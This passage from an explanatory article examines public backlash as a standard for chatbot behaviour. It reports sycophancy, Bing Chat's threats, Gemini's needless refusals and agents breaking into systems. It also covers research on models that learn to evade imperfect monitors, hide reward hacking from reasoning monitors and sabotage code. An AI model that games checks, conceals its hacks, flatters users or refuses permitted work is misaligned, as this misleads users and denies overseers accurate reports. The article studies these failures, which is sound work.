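# Public backlash as a standard for chatbot behavior

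## How chatbot conduct is set, tested and corrected after release

Public backlash against a chatbot is open criticism of how a released model behaves, from users, journalists, politicians or others, that is strong enough to press its maker to respond. Since 2023, such backlash has led Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to change chatbots they had already released, often within days. In these cases the objections determined in practice what had to be removed, so backlash has become a standard for acceptable conduct, though nobody formally adopted it.

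Public backlash comes only after the developer has trained the model toward certain conduct and run a series of checks on the result.

### Shaping conduct

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. This first stage of training produces a model that can continue almost any text but has no consistent way of treating users, so developers then shape how it responds to them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how this is done. The company published it after withdrawing a faulty update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT.

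Developers first gather ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models, and train the new model to imitate them. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

The scores come from reward signals. One signal may measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it, and the developer decides how much each counts. These weights can change which answer scores higher. Suppose, with invented figures, that an answer correcting a user's mistake scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 80 percent of the weight and approval the rest, the correction scores higher, 0.80 to 0.58. If accuracy carries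 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.60, and training will push the model toward sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. The developer in this example can't fix the problem by deleting an instruction, because nobody instructed the model to flatter users.

A system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, is easier to change because the company can rewrite it without retraining the model. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI had instructed its chatbot Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and deleted the instruction within days. Changing the system prompt is a useful first repair because it is fast. In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on the Sunday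 night when it concluded that the update had gone wrong. The rollback to an earlier version started on Monday and took about 24 hours.

Developers also write guidelines for how their chatbots should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, and Anthropic's constitution for its chatbot, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as a crucial part of training. The Model Spec separates hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, from defaults, such as avoiding sycophancy, which they can.

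OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that the company's released models do not yet fully match its guidelines. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons for this. The company usually writes the guidelines up to three months ahead of what its models do. Training can accidentally teach the wrong thing, and models in use meet situations that training did not cover. A model may also give the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. Even so, publishing the guidelines helps critics tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature", as OpenAI puts it.

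### Checks before release

OpenAI's 2025 account also lists the checks that a new version of ChatGPT's model had to go through. Automated evaluations give the model prepared sets of tasks in mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and score the results. They catch only problems that somebody thought to test for. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) have since presented tests drawn from the guidelines, which should help with any conduct the guidelines mention.

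Spot checks are less structured tests in which experienced staff use the model and judge how it feels. OpenAI calls this a "vibe check" and acknowledges that it depends partly on taste. Separate safety evaluations test for serious harm. For the most capable models or risky new features, OpenAI adds red teaming, in which staff and outside testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. In spring 2025, the safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured deception and hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods), but more to track progress than to decide whether to block a launch.

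The last step is an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and the company compares their behavior with that of users on the old one. OpenAI looks at usage patterns, which of two answers people prefer, and clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside answers. These measures are all totals, and a fault can raise them if it pleases the people it harms.

The checks can also disagree. OpenAI released the April 2025 update because its automated scores and A/B results were good, even though some spot checkers were uneasy about it. The company later promised to let poor chatbot conduct block a launch even when the metrics look good.

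Testing before release can miss rare faults that show up once a chatbot has many users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week in spring 2025. If each of them held one conversation a week, a fault that occurs once in a million conversations would appear 500 times a week, but it might never appear in a small trial. This is the argument for iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages and correcting them based on what their use reveals. Microsoft made this argument when it added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, writing in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* (2023) that "this can't be done solely in the lab".

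### What counts as backlash

Companies were withdrawing language software under public pressure before ChatGPT existed. In 2016, Microsoft took its Twitter chatbot Tay offline less than 24 hours after launch, when it began posting racist and misogynist abuse (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*). In November 2022, Meta removed the public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific work, after three days of outcry over the plausible falsehoods it generated, according to VentureBeat (2023).

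Users also give thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, but each click privately records one person's reaction to one answer, so other users can't see it or join in. These private ratings can conflict with public reaction. After Bing Chat's first week, Microsoft reported that 71 percent of users had given its AI-written answers a thumbs-up, while GeekWire described the chatbot as at times "bordering on furious". Both could be true, since the percentage covered answers in general and Microsoft traced the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions.

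An incident report records something that went wrong without putting pressure on anyone to act. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, lists Tay's posts as Incident 6 and includes Microsoft's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), among the reports on that incident. A lawsuit is a legal claim by particular plaintiffs, and it can go ahead whether or not anyone else is angry. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* mentions suits alleging that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm.

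Public outcry may lead a regulator to act, but the regulator then follows its own procedure. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into the social network X in January 2026 over sexualized images that Grok had produced there. When X announced restrictions two days later, Ofcom welcomed them but kept the investigation open. A company may quiet a protest by giving way, but that does not settle whether it broke the law. Ofcom must by law gather evidence and, if it finds a failure, hear the company's response to a provisional decision before making a final one. Fines can reach £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

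### From sighting to rule

The process begins when someone encounters the behavior in ordinary use. In September 2026, for example, Harrison Dupré reported in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (2026) that after Kalie Robins shared a video of herself and her daughter singing, Meta's AI began prompting her to look into information about her family. People need no technical training to find that disturbing. Scholars call it *everyday algorithm auditing* when users detect and probe such behavior. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) argues that users can find faults that organized audits miss, even if they know little about the software.

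Once a user shares a screenshot of a reply, others can judge whether it is wrong, and anyone with access to the chatbot can try the same request. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes users of earlier systems who came together unprompted to form and test theories about suspected bias. Something similar happened with GPT-4o in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted its hidden system prompt and compared the versions from before and after the rollback.

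The press or officials then bring the problem to the attention of people who never used the product. New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published an unsettling conversation with Bing Chat. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, cited Musk among the critics of Google's Gemini. Governments intervened over Grok's images in January 2026, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot, according to Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*.

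The company then changes something, often whatever it can change fastest. Microsoft limited the length of conversations (Microsoft, 2023, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*). Google switched off a feature, a step its senior vice president defended in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). In July 2025 xAI deleted Grok posts that included praise of Hitler (Burke, 2025, *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*) and paused Grok's replies, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. OpenAI brought back a model it had just retired, after complaints about its successor's colder persona (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*).

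Public backlash sometimes leads to a new written rule. OpenAI lists public issues and feedback among the recurring reasons it revises the Model Spec, along with problems its own staff find, policy changes and new products. Backlash can also make a company apply a rule it had written but failed to follow. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 clearly violated the Model Spec, which already had a section on sycophancy.

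The main episodes since 2023 are these:

| Date | Chatbot | Conduct that drew objections | Company's response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Bing Chat (Microsoft) | Belligerent replies to users | Capped chats at 5 turns a session and 50 a day | Matsakis; Microsoft |
| February 2024 | Gemini (Google) | Historically inaccurate images of people; needless refusals | Paused image generation of people | Raghavan |
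| April 2025 | GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | Flattery and excessive agreement | Changed the system prompt, then rolled back | OpenAI |
| July 2025 | Grok (xAI) | Antisemitic posts | Deleted posts, paused replies, changed instructions | Burke; Engadget |
| August 2025 | GPT-4o's removal (OpenAI) | Colder persona of its replacement, GPT-5 | Restored GPT-4o | Roytburg |
| January 2026 | Grok (xAI) | Edited photographs to undress women and children | Limited image tools to subscribers, then restricted such edits | Kapoor |

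Smaller protests are common. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) compares Reddit posts from before and after several model releases, and quotes complaints about lost features, overzealous safety filters and a "generic" manner. Opinion seems to form quickly. For GPT-5, reactions in a window of about nine days correlated at 0.78 with the study's main results. The evidence for some other models is thin. For example, the shortest comparison for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had only 24 posts from before its release.

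### A verdict without a prescription

Public outcry acts as a standard because companies respond to it. When people find a model's behavior intolerable, the developer removes that behavior, much as it might hold back a model that had failed a safety test. But nobody has settled how many people must object or whose objections count. The threshold also varies. ChatGPT appeared two weeks after Galactica's demo was taken down and produced the same kind of plausible falsehoods, but it stayed up.

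Guidelines are meant to be usable in advance. OpenAI wants its rules to be clear enough that one reader could write an answer to a realistic prompt and another could recognize whether it follows them. Public backlash comes after a chatbot has answered, and people can agree that the answer was bad while agreeing on little else. Someone who wants a brisk assistant and someone who wants a warm companion may both dislike a chatbot's praise for a foolish plan, but the developer can't learn from their agreement which tone to use instead.

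After a backlash, a company may still have to work out for itself how its chatbot should behave. Microsoft's cap on conversation length kept Bing Chat out of long conversations but didn't settle how it should behave in them. In April 2025, OpenAI responded to complaints about flattery by returning to the previous version. Four months later, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts, users protested that GPT-5 lacked the social manner of GPT-4o, to which many had become attached. The two protests ruled out too much flattery and too little warmth, but OpenAI still had to decide how to balance them. Raghavan did supply a rule for Gemini. Under it, a general request for football players may call for a range of people, but a request for a specific kind of person or a historical setting calls for an accurate picture.

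People disagree about whether companies should rely on public backlash to judge chatbot behavior. Defenders of iterative deployment argue that developers must learn from public reaction because they cannot foresee everything people will do with a model. Critics reply that the public reacts only after the harm has occurred, and that this standard can reward developers whose models have well-hidden faults. Others want the judgment to rest on written rules, regulators and representative samples of the public rather than on whoever happens to complain.

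## The view that developers must learn from public reaction

Microsoft reported that within a week of Bing Chat's launch, people were using it for "social entertainment", which the company had not fully envisioned, and that a few sessions had lasted two hours. OpenAI was also surprised by how people used ChatGPT. In its 2025 explanation of the flattering GPT-4o update, it wrote that people had started asking for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of even a year earlier. Flattery can do more damage in those conversations than in a chat about holiday plans.

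### The argument for early release

Advocates of iterative deployment say a developer should release each system early, watch what happens and correct it. In their view, a chatbot's conduct depends on how people use it, and nobody can list those uses beforehand, so laboratory tests cover only the ones testers thought of. Early release, they argue, lets the developer find faults while systems are still weak and mistakes do limited damage.

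Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI research executive who co-founded Anthropic, gave an example of the second step during the Bing Chat controversy. According to The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, OpenAI found while training an earlier language model, GPT-3, that it had unanticipated abilities, such as speaking Italian and coding in Python. The company learned only after release, from a user's tweet, that GPT-3 could also make websites in JavaScript. "You have to deploy it to a million people", Amodei said, to discover some of what a model can do. He also worried that a developer could unknowingly build a model that was very good at cyberattacks. This complicates the case for early release, because some of the users who reveal such a skill may want to use it.

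Microsoft made the same argument about a product that was already misbehaving. After Bing's chatbot told Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose he was glad the conversation was "happening out in the open". He said such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft and OpenAI both cited this kind of feedback as a reason for sharing the technology with the public. Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi said the company did not regret the release, according to WGBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023).

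Calling these problems "impossible" to find in testing is too strong. Microsoft traced them to long sessions, which testers can hold as easily as customers can. Mollman (2023) also reported in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that a user in India had complained about similar replies from an earlier version three months before. But customers will still try things that testers don't think of.

In the same month, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* based a strategy for approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans, on this argument. OpenAI called for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", partly because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far. It expected practice with weaker systems to leave fewer situations in which developers had only "one shot to get it right". The company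 also wanted people to figure out together what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".

That last aim gives developers a second reason to study public reaction. It shows them what people are willing to accept, as well as what a model does in use. Better testing might one day replace public reaction as a way to learn what a model does, but laboratory tests can't determine whether people mind a chatbot that contradicts or flatters them, because that depends on the people. A company could survey them instead, but many won't know what they think of a chatbot's manner until they have used it. This is probably the best reason to treat backlash as a standard for chatbot behavior as well as a warning.

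### How much one release teaches about the next

The argument also depends on how AI progresses. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, states that OpenAI now believes progress is continuous. On this view, developers can learn from each system about the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If AGI instead arrived in a sudden leap, developers could only practice for it by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need.

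Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, was not convinced. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports his view that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each differs little from the last. He noted that some of OpenAI's new systems could differ a lot from earlier ones. OpenAI partly concedes this, calling the lessons of earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

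The 2025 statement also started a dispute about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. OpenAI now attributed that caution to its old belief in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, had taken part in discussions about the release and rejected this account. He said OpenAI had already practiced iterative deployment with GPT-2 by releasing it in increments and sharing lessons at each step. He thought the company was setting up a burden of proof that required overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it acted on a concern, and that it would "otherwise, just keep shipping".

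Both sides of that dispute accept that developers learn from release, but they disagree about how much a developer must know before taking the next step. The unpredictability of users doesn't settle this, because it is a reason to release a system and find out what happens, but also to release it to a few people first.

OpenAI has since become more confident in the strategy. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), its chief executive, Sam Altman, called iterative deployment "one of our best decisions ever" and said it had become the industry standard. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) says the worry over GPT-2 was misplaced but led the company to iterative deployment. He promises that OpenAI "will learn quickly and course-correct", and adds that this is not its only safety strategy. In an August 2026 interview, summarized by the Chinese site 虎嗅网 in *奥特曼：AI仍未到“iPhone时刻”，经济惯性让技术适应慢于预期* (2026), he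 described putting each generation of models in front of more than a hundred million users as soon as possible and watching for failures.

Releasing to that many people reveals rare faults, but it also multiplies the harm they do. Suppose, hypothetically, that a fault harms the user in one conversation out of 100,000. A trial of 10,000 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of revealing it. In a million conversations, the fault will almost certainly appear and will harm about ten people. In 500 million, it will harm about 5,000, and the developer will learn little more than it could have learned from the first ten.

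The argument for iterative deployment therefore supports releasing a model to gradually larger groups more than releasing it to everyone at once. Microsoft started Bing Chat as a limited preview, although with users in more than 169 countries. OpenAI tried the April 2025 update on a small number of users and then released it fully within two days. Ten harmed users are enough only if the developer is looking for them. A developer that waits for an outcry may need many more, because most people who get a bad answer don't publish it.

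### Users as auditors

The argument so far depends on the developer wanting to learn. Another defense of public reaction is that it lets users act as a check on the company, which applies even if the developer would rather not learn from it.

In an *algorithm audit*, someone repeatedly queries a system and studies its outputs to draw conclusions about its hidden workings and its effects. Experts have usually run these audits. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* describes an everyday version in which users notice a problem, try to understand it, and then query the system to check whether they are right.

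Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what salary to request for a new job, and the figure seems low. She can't tell from one answer whether her sex affected it. If she posts the exchange, others can send the same request and change only the applicant's sex. If the figures for women are consistently lower, the users have good evidence of bias, even without access to the model or its training data. The company's testers could have run the same comparison, but only if they had thought to check salary advice.

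Users have an advantage here because they use the system in their own circumstances. A person who belongs to a group that the software treats badly may recognize the problem immediately, while an expert from outside that group has to imagine it first. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* cites a series of behavioral studies on how users find such problems, alone and together. The original case for everyday auditing rests on several real episodes in which users alerted others to a problem. These episodes show that users sometimes find faults that experts miss, but not how often users miss them too, because a fault that nobody noticed would not have become a case to study.

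Outside scrutiny can lead a company to drop a feature. Twitter once used AI to choose which part of a photograph to show in a preview. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), independent researchers and Twitter's own team confirmed that the software was significantly more likely to highlight white faces, and the company stopped using it for most previews. The paper argues that auditing before release is far more effective than fixing problems afterward.

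### What happened to companies that researchers named

A company that changes its product after public criticism might have changed it anyway. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) examined this problem by comparing companies that an audit had publicly named with companies it had not named.

The audit was Gender Shades, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. They ran products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ on a diverse set of faces and published the error rates for each group, naming the companies. The products did much worse on some groups than on others, and did badly on darker-skinned women. For the follow-up, Raji and Buolamwini looked at the same three companies again and added Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not named.

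All three companies named in Gender Shades released updates within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini found that the companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had left out, did much worse. Amazon's product had an error rate of 8.66 percent overall and 31.37 percent for darker-skinned women, while Kairos's rates were 6.60 and 22.50 percent.

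This is decent evidence that public naming changes products, but Gender Shades had not measured Amazon or Kairos, the companies used for comparison, so nobody knows whether they had improved over the same months. The sample is also only five companies, and the researchers did not choose at random which ones to name. Still, all three named companies quickly improved for a group on which the audit had embarrassed them.

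By the time of *Saving Face* (2020), researchers had publicly audited Amazon as well, and it too had released an update. *Saving Face* found that Amazon and Microsoft now had smaller gaps between groups in gender classification, the task the public audits had covered, than in the other tasks tested. It concludes that outside audits may give companies a reason to fix only the tasks that the public has seen them fail.

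Chatbot makers may have the same incentive. A company can train its model to avoid the kind of reply that appeared in the screenshots without changing the underlying tendency. Gender Shades gave companies an error rate to reduce, which researchers could measure again later. An outcry over a chatbot's manner usually comes with bad examples but no agreed measure of how often the model produces them, so outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the company has fixed the problem or only hidden it.

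### What the view takes for granted

Public reaction works as a test of conduct only if the public notices the fault, the company repairs the right thing, and the harm done in the meantime is tolerable. The fact that laboratories miss things does not establish any of these conditions.

Gender Shades shows why a problem can be hard to notice. A woman whom the software misclassifies sees one mistake, and she cannot tell from it that the software misclassifies women like her several times as often as other people. Researchers found the pattern by testing many faces and comparing groups. Users can also find a pattern by pooling their results, as in the salary example, but someone has to suspect it first. An insulting reply is much easier to notice, because anyone who reads it can see what is wrong.

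Whether early harm is tolerable depends on what the systems can do. OpenAI assumed low stakes in its 2023 plan and said it would significantly change its approach to continuous deployment if the balance between benefits and dangers shifted. In a 2025 statement, it mentioned possible alternatives, such as limiting a system to trusted users or testing it in secure settings. In October 2026, Altman told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). He was talking about AI in general and made an exception for the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control. Iterative deployment needs the same exception because developers can't correct irreversible harm.

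The stakes were higher by then than in 2023, because OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the computers of several companies and into government systems. In November, Altman described these incidents as lessons and said that contact with reality was the only known way to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), which relayed a New York Times report. The organizations whose systems the agents entered bore some of the harm, and they may not have been OpenAI's customers.

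## The view that public reaction comes too late and can reward hidden faults

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have made two arguments against relying on correction after release. The first is that developers can learn from a failure only if people can recover from it. The second is that developers who penalize only the faults people see may end up with models whose faults people don't see. The arguments are independent, since an irreversible disaster could be obvious to everyone, and a hidden fault could go uncorrected for years while doing only modest harm.

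### Failures that allow no second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the irreversibility argument in his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022). He expects AI to eventually become capable enough for a badly aligned system to kill everyone. He calls the first use of a system at that level the "first critical try", because if it failed, nobody would be left to try again. Until then, developers can learn only from weaker systems. They can't train out a lethal behavior by letting it happen and then giving it a low score. They have to hope that what worked on weak systems will also work on strong ones, but Yudkowsky expects many of the important problems to appear only in the strong ones.

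Yudkowsky doesn't claim that any of this would be impossible with a hundred years and "unlimited retries", which is roughly how science usually proceeds. Most neural networks, for example, used a mathematical function called the sigmoid for decades before researchers found and popularized a better one, the ReLU. The delay did no great harm. Yudkowsky fears that the first dangerous AI systems will depend on methods as immature as the sigmoid, and that there will be no time to find better ones.

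Fixing a chatbot after a backlash works only if there is still time. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o because it still had the earlier one. That remedy fails if the system has already done irreparable damage or if nobody can switch it off.

The argument is hard to dispute for harm that nobody can undo. People disagree about whether developers will get useful practice first. In the online discussion of *The problem*, an essay presenting MIRI's case, one commenter estimated that a three-year period of work on near-human systems would make an AI takeover three times less likely. That is a personal judgment, and the thread also includes the view that nobody can forecast such a period with much confidence. Yudkowsky's premise that weaker systems won't show the important problems is also unproved, and researchers can't fully test it until the stronger systems exist. Even if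 he is entirely right, public backlash could still be a good way to correct a rude chatbot.

### Why penalties can favor hidden faults

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra imagined a company that trains one model on a wide range of tasks, from software development to novel-writing, using people's ratings as the reward. As the model becomes more capable, it learns how its training works and what its raters are likely to miss. The raters sometimes mistakenly score a misleading answer above an honest one. Training therefore favors a model that misleads them in just those cases, because it gets more reward than a model that is always honest.

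If raters catch a deception and penalize it, the model may learn not to deceive people, or only not to deceive them when they are likely to find out. Both lessons fit the penalty equally well. But a model that learns the second lesson scores higher in the rest of its training, because it gives up only the deceptions that would have been penalized. Cotra concludes that penalizing warning signs would probably teach such a model to behave well until it could take control and prevent anyone from lowering its reward.

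In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, had made a related argument that doesn't require the model to care about its reward. Training searches through many ways of behaving and keeps those that perform well. Some of these behaviors could come from a system that seeks influence for its own ends. Such a system would perform well in training because doing so gets it deployed. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems.

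Christiano's essay also gives a milder warning that AI, even without plotting, will be better at improving what people can measure, such as the number of reported crimes, than what they care about, such as the number of crimes. Similarly, a company can reduce complaints about a chatbot without reducing the harm the chatbot causes.

In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) considers an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Let *G* be the extra reward the agent can expect from breaking the rule, *p* the chance that the monitor catches it, and *F* the penalty. Breaking the rule increases the agent's total expected reward when *G* is greater than *p* × *F*.

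Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent gains 5 points by breaking a rule and loses 20 if a monitor catches it. If the monitor catches half of all violations, the expected penalty is 10 points and the agent does better by obeying. If the agent learns to evade the monitor nine times out of ten, the expected penalty falls to 2 points and breaking the rule leaves it 3 points ahead. Baum concludes that more training can make an agent less safe by making it better at evasion. A better monitor helps, but the agent still has an incentive to evade it.

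This shows what training rewards, but a model may learn something different. Training can reinforce only behavior that the model tries, and a model that becomes honest early may never try the deceptions that training would have rewarded. Experiments are needed to find out how often that happens.

### What Bing Chat's threats showed about its goals

Bing Chat was openly hostile. In February 2023, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (Hubinger, 2023) collected screenshots that users had posted. In one, a user asked only where *Avatar 2* was showing, and the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022. In another, it told a user, "My rules are more important than not harming you." Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, couldn't be certain that every example was real but thought they would be hard to fake.

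Hubinger mainly concluded that Microsoft and OpenAI had done a surprisingly bad job of fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a model's conduct. Many of Bing Chat's faults seemed new or worse than ChatGPT's. He didn't know why, but offered a "scary hypothesis" that Bing Chat might run on a larger model, and that faults like these might be harder to remove from larger models.

One commenter objected to calling the chatbot misaligned, arguing that a language model can write that it is thinking about ways to kill someone when it isn't planning anything, just as it can invent a source. Hubinger replied that the examples showed a model doing what its makers presumably didn't want, which requires no claim about its goals. Another commenter thought real intent behind the threats was unlikely, but pointed out that nobody had a principled way to distinguish invented text from planning.

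Someone then suggested a test in which a user would tell Bing Chat that reading a certain actor's name could kill them, and then provoke it. If the chatbot wanted to hurt the user, it could give the name. A reader tried this in about five conversations. Bing Chat often sounded annoyed and ended the chat, but it never gave the name. Five conversations can't settle much, and another reader rejected the test, arguing that a language model only continues text.

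In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Holden Karnofsky also doubted that the chatbot had goals of its own. He thought it was more likely acting out a kind of story it had seen before.

One commenter on *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* offered a less alarming explanation for the hostility. The commenter guessed that Microsoft had fine-tuned an early GPT-4 model on sample dialogues, without the reinforcement learning from human ratings used to train ChatGPT, and later added that this had been confirmed. If so, the episode is evidence of what happens when a company skips a stage of training, but it offers little evidence about whether that stage fails on larger models. It also can't test the concealment argument, which is about models that developers have penalized.

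### Google's accidental penalty

An accident at Google later came much closer to a test. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for *reward hacking* was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working toward an answer. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. For instance, a model asked to repair a program might write code that passes the tests but leaves the program broken.

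Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but the model kept hacking. Features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common, and the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

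A rising share of silent hacks doesn't by itself mean that there were more of them. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent. If the penalty had eliminated most of the openly discussed hacks and left the silent ones alone, the silent share would have risen even though the model had improved. But for the share to reach 36.4 percent that way, the total would have had to fall to about 30, and the signs of hacking instead rose by 26 percent. If the number of hacks grew by as much, there would be about 126 at the end, 46 of them silent, which is roughly four times as many silent hacks as at the start.

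In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less, but weaker evidence that it caused the additional hacking, which might have increased anyway as the model learned what scored well. The run was also small, and Google did not use it for any production model. By the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

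These figures don't establish that the model was trying to hide, since training may have just made certain words less likely. Cotra's argument, however, depends on a model that takes account of who is watching, and there is some evidence for this too. *Why do models task game* reports experiments in which whether the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended partly on its beliefs about oversight and about how capable the grader was. This behavior is still much less than waiting patiently for a chance to take control.

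Hubinger (2025) and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gave a model knowledge of reward-hacking strategies and trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic. The model learned to use these strategies, and it also began to cooperate with malicious actors and attempt sabotage, including in the code for the paper itself. After ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts, it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent, but it behaved well in tests that resembled chats, so people who only chatted with it would have had little to complain about.

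### How public pressure differs from a training penalty

In Google's run, the penalty directly and repeatedly changed the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, without anyone deciding that it should. A public outcry instead puts pressure on the people who run a company. They can ask why the model misbehaved before changing anything, and look for related faults that nobody has complained about.

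A company may respond to backlash just by training the model to avoid the offending replies. Public complaints then determine which replies get a low score, and the process becomes much more like Google's run. A company can also select for hidden faults without any training, by choosing the version of a model that has provoked fewer complaints.

Whether a fault can stay hidden also depends on what people object to. In Google's run, the reasoning was evidence of a fault in the solution, so the evidence could disappear while the fault remained. When a chatbot insults someone, the insult itself is the harm, so if training stops the insults in every kind of conversation, none of that harm remains hidden.

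Flattery is a harder case because a company could train away the gushing tone and leave a chatbot that still endorses foolish plans in more sober language. Users would then have more trouble noticing the fault than before. The argument that backlash can reward hiding faults is most convincing for conduct like this, where users can't tell that anything is wrong with a reply and some of the resulting harms go unreported.

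### Changing the training instead of the reply

*How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes companies that look for situations in which an AI gives false or harmful answers and then penalize it for them. A reader replied that hard-coded limits on the system's output would usually be easier. Such limits may work for slurs, but they wouldn't stop another failure in the essay, in which AI systems use faked data to support their supposed improvements to algorithms, because a filter can't recognize faked data that looks just like real data.

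A better reply is that developers can change the training that produced the fault, as OpenAI tried to do after the April 2025 update. The experiment by Hubinger and colleagues supports this. They found three measures that worked, none of which consisted of punishing the bad behavior that observers happened to see. The measures were preventing the model from hacking, giving it more varied safety training, and telling it during training that hacking was acceptable. With the third measure, the model could learn to hack without also learning to misbehave more generally.

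Cotra's conclusion allows for such measures, since it applies only "without specific countermeasures". Karnofsky attaches the same condition to his argument in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* that today's methods would probably lead to disaster if they produced powerful enough AI. So the disagreement is partly about whether developers will take the necessary measures in time. One participant in the discussion of Hubinger's post was pessimistic, comparing chatbot makers to programmers who patched memory errors in the language C one at a time instead of switching to safer languages. Decades later, attackers were still finding new errors to exploit.

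In December 2026, Cawley reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, as we would expect if changes to training had worked. But a fall in measured cheating is reassuring only if the measurement also catches cheating that the model doesn't mention. Anyone who judged Google's run by the model's written reasoning would have thought it was going well.

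### Whether a visible failure makes people act

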